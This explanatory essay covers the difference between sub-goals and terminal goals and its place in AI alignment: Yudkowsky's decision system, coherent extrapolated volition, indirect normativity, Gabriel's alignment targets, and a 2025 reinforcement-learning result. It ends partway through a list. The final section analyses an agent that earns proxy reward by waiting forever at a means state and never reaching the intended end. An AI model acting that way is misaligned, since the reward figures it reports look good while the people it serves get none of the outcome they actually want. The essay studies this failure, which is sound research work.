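# Sub-goals and terminal goals: telling what people want for now from what they value in the end

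## What is the difference between a sub-goal and a terminal goal?

A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, and a sub-goal is something she wants for what she expects to get from it. Someone who wants a train ticket usually wants it because she wants to be in another town. If she learns that the trains have stopped, she loses interest in the ticket but still wants to get to the town. Philosophers have distinguished means from ends since Plato and Aristotle. The distinction has more recently become a practical matter in AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that act in accordance with what people want or value. Some researchers have proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Any such proposal requires a way to tell sub-goals from terminal goals.

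A *terminal goal* (also called a final goal, intrinsic goal or terminal value) is something a person wants for its own sake. A *sub-goal*, or instrumental goal, is something a person wants because they expect it to bring about something else. Often nobody has yet worked out which of the two a given want is. Here, a *momentary aim* means whatever a person wants in a particular situation, before that is known.

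The traditional way to get from a sub-goal to a terminal goal is to keep asking why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) applies this to helping people in need. Helping is good because it is good for people's needs to be met, and that may be good because it pleases them, but eventually the only answer left is that the thing just is good. The entry is about what is good, but we can question what someone wants in the same way. In that case the answers end in a fact about her psychology, which may or may not reflect well on her. The same thing can also be both kinds of goal. The University of Hong Kong's teaching page *Intrinsic values* gives the example of owning a dog, which a person may want both for its own sake and for companionship.

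Some things are part of an end without causing it, as a good conversation is part of a friendship. Philosophers often count these *constitutive parts* as means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), which contrasts flicking a switch to light a room with playing one measure of a sonata. The switch causes the light and could be replaced by a candle, but the measure is part of the sonata, so a pianist can't leave it out and still give the same performance.

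*Elicitation* is any procedure for finding out what people want or value by watching their choices or asking them. *Extrapolation* is working out what a person would want under better conditions, such as with more knowledge or more time to think.

### A decision system that keeps the two apart

English blurs the distinction. Someone whose sister is ill will say that he wants her to live and that he wants to give her penicillin, with the same verb for both, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the early writers on AI alignment, pointed out in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). He first tried to draw the line in words: instrumental values are desirable strictly on condition of their expected consequences, terminal values without any such condition. Then he produced a case that breaks the definition. If saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would not give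 her the penicillin. It would be odd to conclude that he had never valued her life for itself. So he gave up on English and wrote down a small decision system with four elements:

- the possible outcomes: the sister lives, or the sister dies;
- the possible actions: give penicillin, or do not;
- a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome for each action: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3.

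The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome times its probability given that action, added up over all the outcomes:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Giving penicillin therefore scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and withholding it scores 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. The system picks the action with the higher score.

Terminal goals are whatever the utility function assigns numbers to. Penicillin has no utility of its own and matters only because it changes the probabilities of outcomes. An outcome in this system includes everything that happens, which also resolves the black hole puzzle. "She recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" is a single outcome with its own, very low, utility, so a brother can refuse it and still value her life for its own sake.

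Yudkowsky stresses that utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility belongs to actions. He uses this distinction against an old argument that everyone is selfish, which claims that a mother who helps her son really wants the pleasant belief that he is doing well. If a mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, a defender of the argument replies that she must have attached more importance to that choice than to any other. This is true in the sense that she ranked the action highest, but the same is true of anything anybody chooses. It doesn't show which outcome she was trying to reach, which in her case was a living son. The same mistake could make any strongly felt sub-goal look like a terminal goal, since a person who badly wants to take a step may want the step itself or only what it leads to.

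Sub-goals have disappeared from this system because actions lead straight to outcomes, with no intermediate steps to want. Sub-goals return once the system includes a map of how events cause other events. Suppose event B tends to lead to C however B came about. A planner who wants C can then look for a way to get B instead of working through every possible sequence of actions from the beginning. B now has instrumental value, which on Yudkowsky's account is purely a way to save computation.

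He calls it a leaky abstraction, a programmers' term for a simplification that works until a detail it leaves out matters. Someone who wants chocolate from the supermarket wants to get into her car, but she would not tear off the door with a steam shovel to do so. "Getting into the car is good" is a stored result that holds for the usual ways of getting in. When considering an unusual way, she has to set that result aside and work out the expected utility of the actual act.

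Once a person's utilities are fixed, their sub-goals depend entirely on probabilities, so they change with the person's factual beliefs. A brother who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would fight to keep it away from his sister, even though his utility function had not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Her wish to mix the contents with tonic makes sense given what she believes. If a friend told her the bottle contained petrol, she would lose that wish but still want a gin and tonic.

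### The street plan

Dana, a shopkeeper, wants a rival group's plan for her street to fail. She gives her shop a 0.8 chance of surviving without the plan and a 0.4 chance with it. Let the shop's survival have utility 1 and its closure utility 0, and suppose for now that nothing else is at stake for her. Her expected utility is then 0.8 if the plan fails and 0.4 if it goes through, so the plan's failure is worth 0.4 to her.

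All of that 0.4 comes from the shop. Suppose Dana also wants the town council to pass a motion against the plan, and that the motion would certainly defeat the plan and nothing else would. By the same arithmetic, the motion is worth 0.4. Adding the values of the motion and the defeat gives 0.8, but the shop's chance of surviving has gone up by only 0.4. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an online reference entry, makes the general point that a sum of all the instrumental values in a web of events is not meaningful, because it may count the same value more than once. Terminal value does not depend on what happens later. In the middle of a campaign, Dana may talk with equal heat about the signatures, the motion, the newspaper article and the defeat, even though the shop may be the only one of Dana's goals that is valued for itself.

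The shortcut fails here as well. Suppose the only way left to beat the plan is for Dana to sell the shop and give the money to the campaign. Defeating the plan would normally save the shop, but selling the shop to defeat the plan would not, so Dana will not sell if she is thinking clearly. *Creating Friendly AI*, an earlier and much longer text by Yudkowsky, describes desirability as flowing backward from ends to means along predictions of what leads to what. Yudkowsky notes that it usually, but not always, passes down a whole chain of such links.

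Now suppose new figures put the shop's chance of surviving at 0.8 whether or not the plan is defeated. Defeating the plan is then worth 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so an ideal decision system would immediately drop the sub-goal. Dana may drop it too, which would leave nothing to explain. But suppose she believes the new figures and still wants the group to lose.

Her wish for the group's defeat could be a habit that has outlasted its reason. She has treated the defeat as a good thing for months and has never checked whether it still is. Yudkowsky suspects that people don't store the full history of how they came to their values. If he is right, a want whose reason has gone may feel the same as a want that never needed one.

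She could also have another end that nobody has named, such as loyalty to her neighbours. Perhaps the plan would hurt the café next door. Defeating the plan would then still be a sub-goal, and the zero would be wrong because the calculation left out an outcome Dana cares about.

Or she wants their defeat as such. In that case the defeat has a number of its own in her utility function, and no discovery about shops or cafés will remove it. (Whether people ever do want a rival's defeat in this way, or only appear to, is disputed.)

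These explanations make different predictions, though the differences are not always easy to observe. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, observes that people can mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one when the two ordinarily go together, and he recommends thought experiments that separate them. For instance, to find out whether someone values biodiversity for itself, one can ask about a rare rodent species that has no effect on anything else. In Dana's case, one could imagine that the café is as safe as her shop. If her wish goes away, loyalty was probably behind it. One could also imagine that the group quietly withdraws the plan. That would satisfy her if she only wanted the street left alone, but not if she wanted the group beaten. Habit is harder to identify, because someone acting from habit may give the same answers as someone who wants the defeat for itself, at least until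 she notices where the want came from. Yudkowsky thinks that questions of the form "Would you do X if Y" can often uncover the source of a value, but warns that misleading dilemmas and arguments with gaps spoil many such attempts.

The shop's survival may also be a sub-goal. The arithmetic gave it a utility of 1, as though Dana wanted a shop for its own sake, but she may want it for the income or because she likes working for herself. Yudkowsky makes the same point about people who want to ban guns to reduce crime. Reducing crime matters because of people's lives and happiness, though it can look like a terminal goal. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on a site for alignment researchers, concedes that nobody knows how well the concept applies to organic beings.

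### What "terminal" does not mean

A terminal goal need not be important. Arbital's example is eating chocolate, for a person who simply enjoys it. Penicillin is a sub-goal, even though the sister's life depends on it. In the formalism, a terminal goal can have a utility of 0.001, while a sub-goal can be worth nearly as much as the end it serves if that end is very unlikely without it.

A terminal goal need not be long-term either. Someone may want to hear a four-minute song only for the pleasure it gives while it lasts, whereas hardly anyone wants a pension for its own sake, even if it is forty years off. If anything, instrumental value is more closely tied to the future. Arbital describes it as depending on what happens after an event, while terminal value can usually be assessed at the event itself.

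The confusion with "morally good" is more serious, because it gives people a reason to deny that an ugly want could be terminal. A reader who commented on *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* pointed out that a sadist could have causing pain to others as a terminal value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates the two questions, and gives the example of a villain in good health. His health is good for him, and not merely because of what it leads to, yet one can consistently hold that it is morally bad that he has it. So if Dana turns out to want the group's defeat for its own sake, that describes what she values but does not justify the wish, and whether anyone acting on her behalf should give it weight is a separate question.

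*A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) reports that several philosophers separate intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties, from final value, which a thing has as an end. A woman may treasure her grandmother's ring for its own sake but care nothing for an identical ring. She values the ring partly for its history, which is not an internal property, but she isn't using it to get anything else. In this report, a terminal goal is something valued as an end, whether or not its value is also intrinsic in this narrower sense.

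Writers on AI alignment use these terms even more loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 computer-science papers published up to November 2023 and found that they used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what an AI should align with. One person read and coded the papers, and the review doesn't report how many of them did this. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also finds that alignment work rarely deals explicitly with the difference between values and preferences. McKinlay and colleagues propose that values are the most general and abstract of the three, goals are what a person forms from her values in a particular context, and preferences are her priorities among options in light of both.

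That scheme is useful, but it does not separate means from ends. Dana's wish to see the plan defeated counts as a goal because she formed it in a particular context, whether she wants the defeat for the shop's sake or for its own. Using the word "preference" makes the difference even harder to see. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that the usual methods of training AI on human feedback substitute preferences for values and treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. Suppose such a system asked Dana, before and after the new figures came in, whether she would prefer the plan to fail. She would say yes both times, and the system would record the same preference twice, even though her first answer was about her shop and her second cannot have been.

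## What should an extrapolation of someone's wishes do with momentary aims?

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a way to find the wishes behind answers like Dana's. He was asking what goal people should give an AI far more capable than any human. He suggested that the AI should predict what people would want under better conditions, find where those wishes agree, and act on the agreement. He calls what a person wants in this extrapolated sense her *volition*, and contrasts it with her *decision*, what she actually chooses. The better conditions an extrapolation assumes are its *idealisation*.

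Some momentary aims should obviously drop out of an extrapolation, and the essay opens with one of these.

### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but his helper knows that it is in box B. Although Fred's decision is for box A, his volition is for box B because he wants the diamond.

Yudkowsky describes in four ways what would be wrong with simply giving Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will look back and wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted the box with the diamond, and picked A only because he guessed the diamond was there. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have picked B. These are different tests that happen to agree here. Only the third concerns means and ends. The others depend on his feelings, regrets and better-informed choices, which could change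 for reasons unrelated to a mistaken means.

In the decision system from the previous section, suppose getting the diamond has utility 1, not getting it has utility 0, and Fred thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the diamond is in box A. He scores box A at 0.7 and box B at 0.3. With the right information, he scores A at 0 and B at 1, so he chooses B instead. His utility function stays the same, because his wish for box A was a sub-goal based on a mistaken probability.

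A helper who knows Fred's volition still has to decide how to help him. The helper could tell Fred the truth, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

### Which aims each clause could remove

Yudkowsky describes the better conditions in a sentence he calls poetic, then explains it clause by clause. The clause *knew more* covers aims that rest on a factual mistake, like Fred's wish for box A. Knowing more would remove Dana's wish to defeat the plan if she wanted only to protect her shop, or a café that also turned out to be safe, but not if she wants the group beaten for its own sake.

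It is less clear what this clause does when the person resists. Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would still be indignant to find box A empty. He calls this Fred's volition muddled and says no more about it. Dana could easily be in the same state, refusing to look at the new figures but furious if she later learned that she had given up a year of evenings for nothing.

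*Thought faster* covers aims that rest on poor planning. Someone may be about to use an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to get a banana, but with another week's thought would find a simpler way and prefer it. Dana might see that a longer lease would protect her shop better than any campaign. This clause is also the most likely to correct aims held out of habit. Dana has already heard the figures, so more facts about the street may not help, but with time to think she may ask herself why she still cares about the vote.

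The clause *had grown up farther together* bears most obviously on disputes. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people nicer, not to model who someone would become by making all her decisions alone in a padded cell. If Dana had sat on school committees with members of the group for ten years, she might no longer think of them as rivals, but she might also have come to hold grudges against them. Yudkowsky allows the extrapolation to ignore some social influences, and says it need not seek out the most appealing trash-talk television. Somebody then has to decide which influences count, because a bitter campaign among like-minded neighbours is also a way of growing up together.

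The condition *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* lets people decide which of their desires count. The procedure first checks whether Fred wants a given desire included, then works out what his extrapolated volition wants. This could remove a craving, or something he wanted only while he was angry. But the result depends heavily on which Fred answers, because an angry Fred may insist on including the anger. Yudkowsky requires the procedure to be consistent under reflection, so that it takes into account only what the person would want it to. He acknowledges that several procedures might pass this test and produce different results, which he accepts as long as the results are good.

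### Fred and Steve

The remaining clause about individuals, *were more the people we wished we were*, covers aims that a person has but would rather not have. Yudkowsky explains it with a murder. In the simpler version, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to kill Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky would not call it helping Fred to kill Steve on his behalf. (He wouldn't kill Steve in any case, he adds, and is asking only whether it would count as help.)

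In the longer version, Fred has decided to kill Steve. When asked why, he says that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. Yudkowsky supposes that we can look inside Fred's mind and see that he believes, at least in words, that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. Fred also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He will one day learn that celestial beings are a myth, but the extrapolation predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will survive the discovery and grow stronger over the years. The history of his decision shows that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. When the extrapolation reduces the hatred, the resulting Fred repudiates the killing and is horrified that he ever wanted it. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

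Fred's case partly resembles the diamond case, because he is mistaken about his own reasons. If he really wanted to protect people, killing Steve would be a sub-goal, and he would drop it on learning that Steve was harmless or that a locked door would keep everyone safe. Since he hates Steve, he would more likely look for another justification. He needs to learn that hatred is his real motive. Learning this may convince him that he shouldn't kill Steve, but it won't necessarily stop him wanting to.

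To remove the wish itself, the extrapolation has to change what Fred wants. If Fred wants Steve's death as an end, reducing his hatred means rewriting his utility function. But Fred may only want relief from his hatred and expect to get it by killing Steve, which would make the killing a sub-goal. Yudkowsky's procedure doesn't depend on which is true, because it sorts desires by whether Fred endorses them, not by whether they are means or ends.

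The later Fred's horror can't be enough to justify reducing his hatred in the extrapolation, because almost any desire would fail the same test. A mother who stopped loving her son might regret the years she had spent on him, but nobody would infer that his welfare had never been part of her volition. Fred differs from her in that he already wishes he didn't hate. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would think of Fred's regret over Steve as much like his regret over box A. That seems right for someone who would choose the modification, but it doesn't help with someone who would refuse it.

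So the extrapolation does rely on a further rule, which is roughly that a desire doesn't count if the person, on reflection, would want to be without it. People with the same hatred can then end up with different volitions. Suppose Fred came from a family that honours feuds and was ashamed of hating Steve so little. If that shame survived more knowledge and more thought, becoming the person he wished he was would make him more determined to kill Steve. A soldier might likewise want to be rid of his pity for prisoners. Yudkowsky hopes for better. He distinguishes the human, which is what people are, from the *humane*, which is what they wish they were. He thinks extrapolation brings out the good in human nature, though he says he isn't sure about that.

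Dana's case now depends on what she thinks of her own wish. If she wants the group beaten for its own sake but dislikes herself for enjoying the thought of their embarrassment, this clause removes the aim. If she thinks that people who threaten a street deserve to lose, and still thinks so after every correction, the aim stays, and it would be a mistake to call it momentary just because it began in a quarrel.

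Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, reduces the individual clauses to more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. It applies them to two hostile wishes. Someone wants revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations could change his mind. Someone else campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes she is acting out of the goodness of her heart. If she could see a printout of her emotions, she would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change her mind about the ban. Both examples stipulate the change of mind, but another campaigner might read the printout, recognise the bitterness, and still want the ban. The restatement concedes that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should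 control which others.

A companion page on the discussion site LessWrong, about extrapolated volition as a moral theory, distinguishes valid arguments from those that merely change people's minds. A powerful AI might find rotating patterns of pixels that in effect hack a human brain. If Dana forgave the group after watching one, the forgiveness would not have come from reflection. The extrapolation therefore needs standards for what counts as a good reason to change, and the page proposes those that people themselves would endorse.

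### Why a distant self can veto more easily than command

An extrapolation can also go wrong by going too far. Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how much to trust one, though he calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nothing the AI can work out today settles which way it will go, her volition about the banana is spread.
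- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A person might not want the banana if she got it, but complain that she wanted one if she didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps are that lead to it. At a short distance she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance she would find the wish blankly incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

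Giving Fred box B is a short-distance extrapolation, and sparing Steve is a medium-distance one. For Dana, dropping the campaign because the shop doesn't need it is probably a short step, while forgiving the group may be a medium one. Whether she forgives them could depend on who she happens to sit next to at a wedding, which is an example of spread. If she wanted the group gone but would miss the fight as soon as they left, her wish would be muddled.

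All three measures weaken what an extrapolated self can ask for, but they weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

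The asymmetry comes from how much of the future each instruction takes up. A veto rules out a narrow range of futures and leaves the others open, whereas a command steers everyone into a narrow range and closes the others off. Yudkowsky accordingly asks for less agreement before a veto than before a command. Nobody today could check the reasons of a self whom nobody today can understand, and a needless veto will usually do less damage than a mistaken command. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic even for that, the AI should not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down. (Between friends he would stop far sooner, at the point where the friend would readily agree.)

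This suits many momentary aims. Fred's later self can stop the murder without having to say what Fred should do about Steve instead. Yudkowsky says that a present wish, even a whim of the moment, still counts for something in a person's volition, although predictable horror later on may outweigh it.

Dana's aim is harder to place because she wants to stop something. The plan is one narrow future for the street, so a wish to block it needs relatively little support under this rule. If a later Dana wanted to prevent the group's humiliation, that would also be a veto. Preferring vetoes to commands therefore doesn't decide between the two wishes, and many hostile aims can take the form of a veto.

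The group's members have volitions of their own. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes *cohere*, and he doesn't treat coherence as a simple majority vote. A strong, unmuddled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. If Dana's neighbours and the group still disagreed about the street after extrapolation, there would be little for the AI to act on. Arbital compares such disagreements to differences over pizza toppings. Nearly everyone would want an AI to keep them from being turned into paperclips, so it could act on that wish, but it should let people choose their own toppings.

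Yudkowsky also considers a much more serious conflict, in which terrorist programmers want their religion to conquer the world but are cautious enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give to an enemy who was building such an AI. Telling him to adopt their religion is useless, since he would never do it. The best advice they can find is to distrust his present self, extrapolate a wiser one, and include the whole world in the extrapolation. They can follow this advice themselves because they expect everyone to accept Islam in the end. So each side could accept the procedure while still wanting to defeat the other, as long as nobody had seen the result.

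### A simulated person with centuries to think

Other writers have tried to get from present wishes to considered ones without Yudkowsky's list of clauses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general strategy *indirect normativity*. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) turned this into an exact definition of a goal.

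*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, summarises the construction. A mathematical model of one human brain would spend centuries in a specified environment reflecting on the nature of the good, and the AI's utility function is whatever utility function that brain comes up with. A definition like this can be exact even if nobody can work out the answer, just as "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" picks out a single number that would be very hard to compute. The hope is that an AI could at least approximate the result of the centuries of reflection.

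Yudkowsky's clauses specify the respects in which a person should improve, while Christiano's construction gives someone time and good conditions and lets them decide what counts as improvement. If the simulated person were Dana, she would surely soon realize that the defeat does nothing for her shop. Her grudge is harder to predict. Without the street and the group around her, she might forget it, or she might spend a century turning it into a principle with nobody to contradict her, which is roughly what Yudkowsky feared about the padded cell. If the simulated person were somebody else, Dana's wishes would matter only as far as that person decided they should.

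The blog post objects that choices about the set-up are hidden moral choices. Its author is less charitable when he is hungry, so perhaps the simulated brain should never get hungry. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of why people care about one another. Perhaps the simulated brain could get hungry but make no decisions while hungry. Other choices, such as how long to run the simulation, may affect the outcome just as much.

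Anger raises the same difficulty as hunger, and most aims formed in a conflict depend on it. If the designers leave anger out of the simulation, those aims disappear before the reflection starts, and the simulated person never considers whether any of them was worth keeping. If they include it, the anger may influence how the simulated person judges that anger.

As far as Christiano knew, the formalisation was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

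### Ideal preferences and five alternatives

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six possible targets for AI alignment. One of them, which Gabriel calls both "ideal preferences" and "informed preferences or desires", is what a person would want the AI to do if she were rational and informed. Suppose Dana has seen the new figures and still wants the plan to fail, and her AI assistant follows one of Gabriel's targets.

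| The AI aligns with | What it does for Dana |
|---|---|
| Instructions | It fights the plan exactly as she says, and might sell her shop to pay for the campaign if she forgot to forbid that. |
| Expressed intentions | It fights the plan but leaves the shop alone, because she plainly didn't mean it to go that far. |
| Revealed preferences | It sees months of campaigning and infers that she wants the plan to fail. |
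| Informed preferences | It stops if she only wanted to save the shop, and carries on if she wants the group beaten for its own sake. |
| Interests or well-being | It looks after her income, health and friendships, and fights the plan only if that is good for her. |
| Values | It does what it morally ought to do, as Dana or her society defines that, and may refuse to help humiliate anyone. |

Informed preferences fully resolve the diamond case but not the Steve case, because, as Gabriel notes following Hume, someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end, including one that harms other people. Gabriel also points out that people sometimes want others to fail in painful ways. An AI that follows informed preferences may therefore still need limits on what it is allowed to do.

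Some philosophers would include those limits in the definition of rationality. On their view, a person who neglects her health and relationships to devote her life to counting blades of grass is irrational, however well she counts, because the goal is worthless. A wish for someone's painful failure might be irrational in the same way. Gabriel thinks this notion of rationality is too contested to rely on. He prefers to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

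Yudkowsky looks for the extra rule in what the person wishes she were like, so he has little basis for objecting to a Dana who thinks well of her grudge, at least until he consults everyone else. Gabriel instead takes the rule from principles, so he can refuse to help that Dana without claiming that she doesn't really want what she says she wants. But somebody has to choose those principles, and we can't learn from a refusal based on them whether her wish was a means or an end.

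### What became of the 2004 proposal

Yudkowsky called his essay on coherent extrapolated volition "already obsolete" and added that for all he knew he might scrap the idea in 2005. People sometimes report that he disowned the idea almost as soon as he published it, but his complaint was narrower. He had mixed up two purposes, designing a starting procedure that finds out what humanity wants and describing a world that would be pleasant to live in. He decided that the rules about coherence and influence, including the preference for vetoes, belonged mainly to the second. In a starting procedure, they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, because people would hardly ever agree strongly enough on something better. He did not change his definition of volition or his verdicts on Fred.

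Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presented the idea as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into a machine. LessWrong's entry on the proposal lists two main problems: it would be extremely difficult to implement, and human values may not converge. The entry also quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that the AI should act on the parts of a person's extrapolated wishes that fit together and keep options open elsewhere. He never meant "coherent" as a prediction that the wishes would fit together.

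Arbital's restatement still treats coherent extrapolated volition as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, but only for builders who are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated goal. It advises against trying this with a first AI, which should probably do limited tasks instead. One reason is that even phrases like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem to depend on value judgements. If the procedure finds hardly any agreement, the builders have probably defined extrapolation badly and should think again. But they can't just try definitions until one gives acceptable results, because the first to pass would probably still have flaws, all of them hidden.

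The restatement also considers what to do if hostile or callous wishes survive. Perhaps 90 per cent of people, under any reasonable extrapolation, would endorse a world in which they could own and hurt artificial people. The suggested safeguard is to extrapolate everyone, then approve or reject the result according to the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the result is rejected, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. The new result is judged in the same way, and a second rejection shuts the AI down. The exclusion is an explicit rule about which ends count, and it could remove a wish that its owner fully endorses. If part of Dana would crush the group as soon as it had the power, without caring what became of them, the second extrapolation would leave that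 part out.

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note about people who genuinely want to harm others, rather than threatening harm as a bargaining tactic. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out a flaw in one way of combining extrapolated wishes, which uses bargaining and makes a randomly chosen person dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven is good. Even if every other possible dictator would create a heaven for all, an ordinary person's expected utility from the lottery is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Ordinary people would therefore give up almost everything to avoid the lottery, and the 1 per cent could take the whole future in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the lottery. He wrote that anyone who can't reliably see this flaw,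 possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

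## What goes wrong when an AI treats a means as an end?

Coherent extrapolated volition is a plan for an AI that nobody has built. Existing AI systems learn what people want from much simpler evidence, often just which of two options a person picked, and they can easily mistake a means for an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) worked out how much damage that mistake can do.

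Their first example is Alice, whose AI assistant learns her likes and dislikes by watching her choices. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like them better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant sees the same choice either way, but Alice needs different help in each case. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she is thinking of her health, it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream.

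Treating a means as an end can have worse results than too many vegetables. Marklund and colleagues show that in some environments, an AI that gets credit for reaching the means gets that far and stops. This can happen even though people value the means because it leads to the end, which is a reason to expect the AI to at least make progress along the route a person would take.

### Mixing reward with state value

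The argument uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the *agent*) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The *reward* of each state the agent can be in is a number that measures how good that state is in itself, while its *state value* is the reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. For someone with toothache, being in the dentist's chair has a low reward but a high state value. Terminal goals therefore belong in the reward, and a sub-goal is typically a state with little reward of its own but a high state value.

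Designers rarely know the true reward function, r, so the agent works from a stand-in, or *proxy*, r̂. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy *conflates* reward and state value if it is a weighted mixture of the two, apart from its scale and starting point:

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*

Here V\* is the state value for an agent that acts as well as possible, measured as the total by which future rewards will exceed the long-run average. The weight β, the *degree of conflation*, is greater than 0 and at most 1. When β is 1, the agent receives state value as though it were reward. The positive number c and the constant k appear because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which behaviour scores best.

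A proxy of this kind can come from people's choices, because people, like Alice, choose based on what they expect later as well as what they enjoy now.

### An agent that waits for ever

To see what conflation does, Marklund and colleagues built a model with only three states:

- The *common state* has reward 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, and then arrives in the means state.
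- The *means state* has reward −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the end state.
- The *end state* has a large reward, M, and leads straight back to the common state.

The agent's objective is to maximise its average reward per step over the long run. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the means state and one in the end state. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 over those 102 steps, so the intended route averages 19/102, or about 0.19, a step. No other behaviour does better. The worst behaviour is to enter the means state and stay there, which earns −1 a step.

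Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except in the means state, where it gives a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under this proxy, a round trip earns 1 + 20 = 21 over 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while waiting in the means state earns 1 a step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore wait there for ever and earn a true reward of −1 a step.

The agent is always one step from the end state, and the proxy correctly gives that state twenty times the reward of the means state. But after collecting the reward of 20, the agent has to spend about a hundred steps earning nothing. An agent that tossed a coin at every step to decide whether to move or stay would earn much more true reward. Its round trips would take 203 steps on average and earn 18, or about 0.09 a step.

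The same error can be harmless if the agent can reach the terminal goal more often. With ε at 1/15, a round trip takes 17 steps and earns 21 under the proxy, or about 1.24 a step. Waiting earns 1 a step, so the agent takes the intended route. The two options tie when ε is 1/19 and a round trip takes 21 steps.

A proxy reward of about 1 for the means state needs only a little conflation. These are the figures for M = 20 and ε = 1/100, with the common state set to 0 throughout:

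| State | True reward | State value | Proxy reward with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| End | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The means state has a value of 18.6, almost as high as the end state's, because the reward of 20 is only one step away. One tenth of that value is enough to turn a penalty of 1 into a reward of nearly 1.

Like the sum that counted the survival of Dana's shop twice, the proxy counts the end twice, in full at the end state and in part at the means state. But the agent can collect the partial reward repeatedly without ever reaching the end.

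### How slight is slight?

Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every way of acting that maximises the proxy earns a true average of −1.

The proof shows that, for a minimum degree β₀, the failure occurs whenever ε is below β₀/3 and M is above 9/β₀². If β₀ is 0.1, that means an ε below 1/30 and an M above 900. The failure can also occur at a much smaller M, as it did in the table with an M of 20.

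The theorem shows that no single level of conflation is safe for every M and ε, but some conflation can still be safe in a particular environment. With M at 20 and ε at 1/100, the agent takes the intended route as long as β stays below about 0.06. With ε at 1/15, that limit rises to about 0.13. A designer who had reduced β to 0.01 would still need to know how good the end is, and how rarely the agent can reach it, before she could call the proxy safe.

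Two properties of the model produce the failure, and Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in other environments that share them:

1. Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
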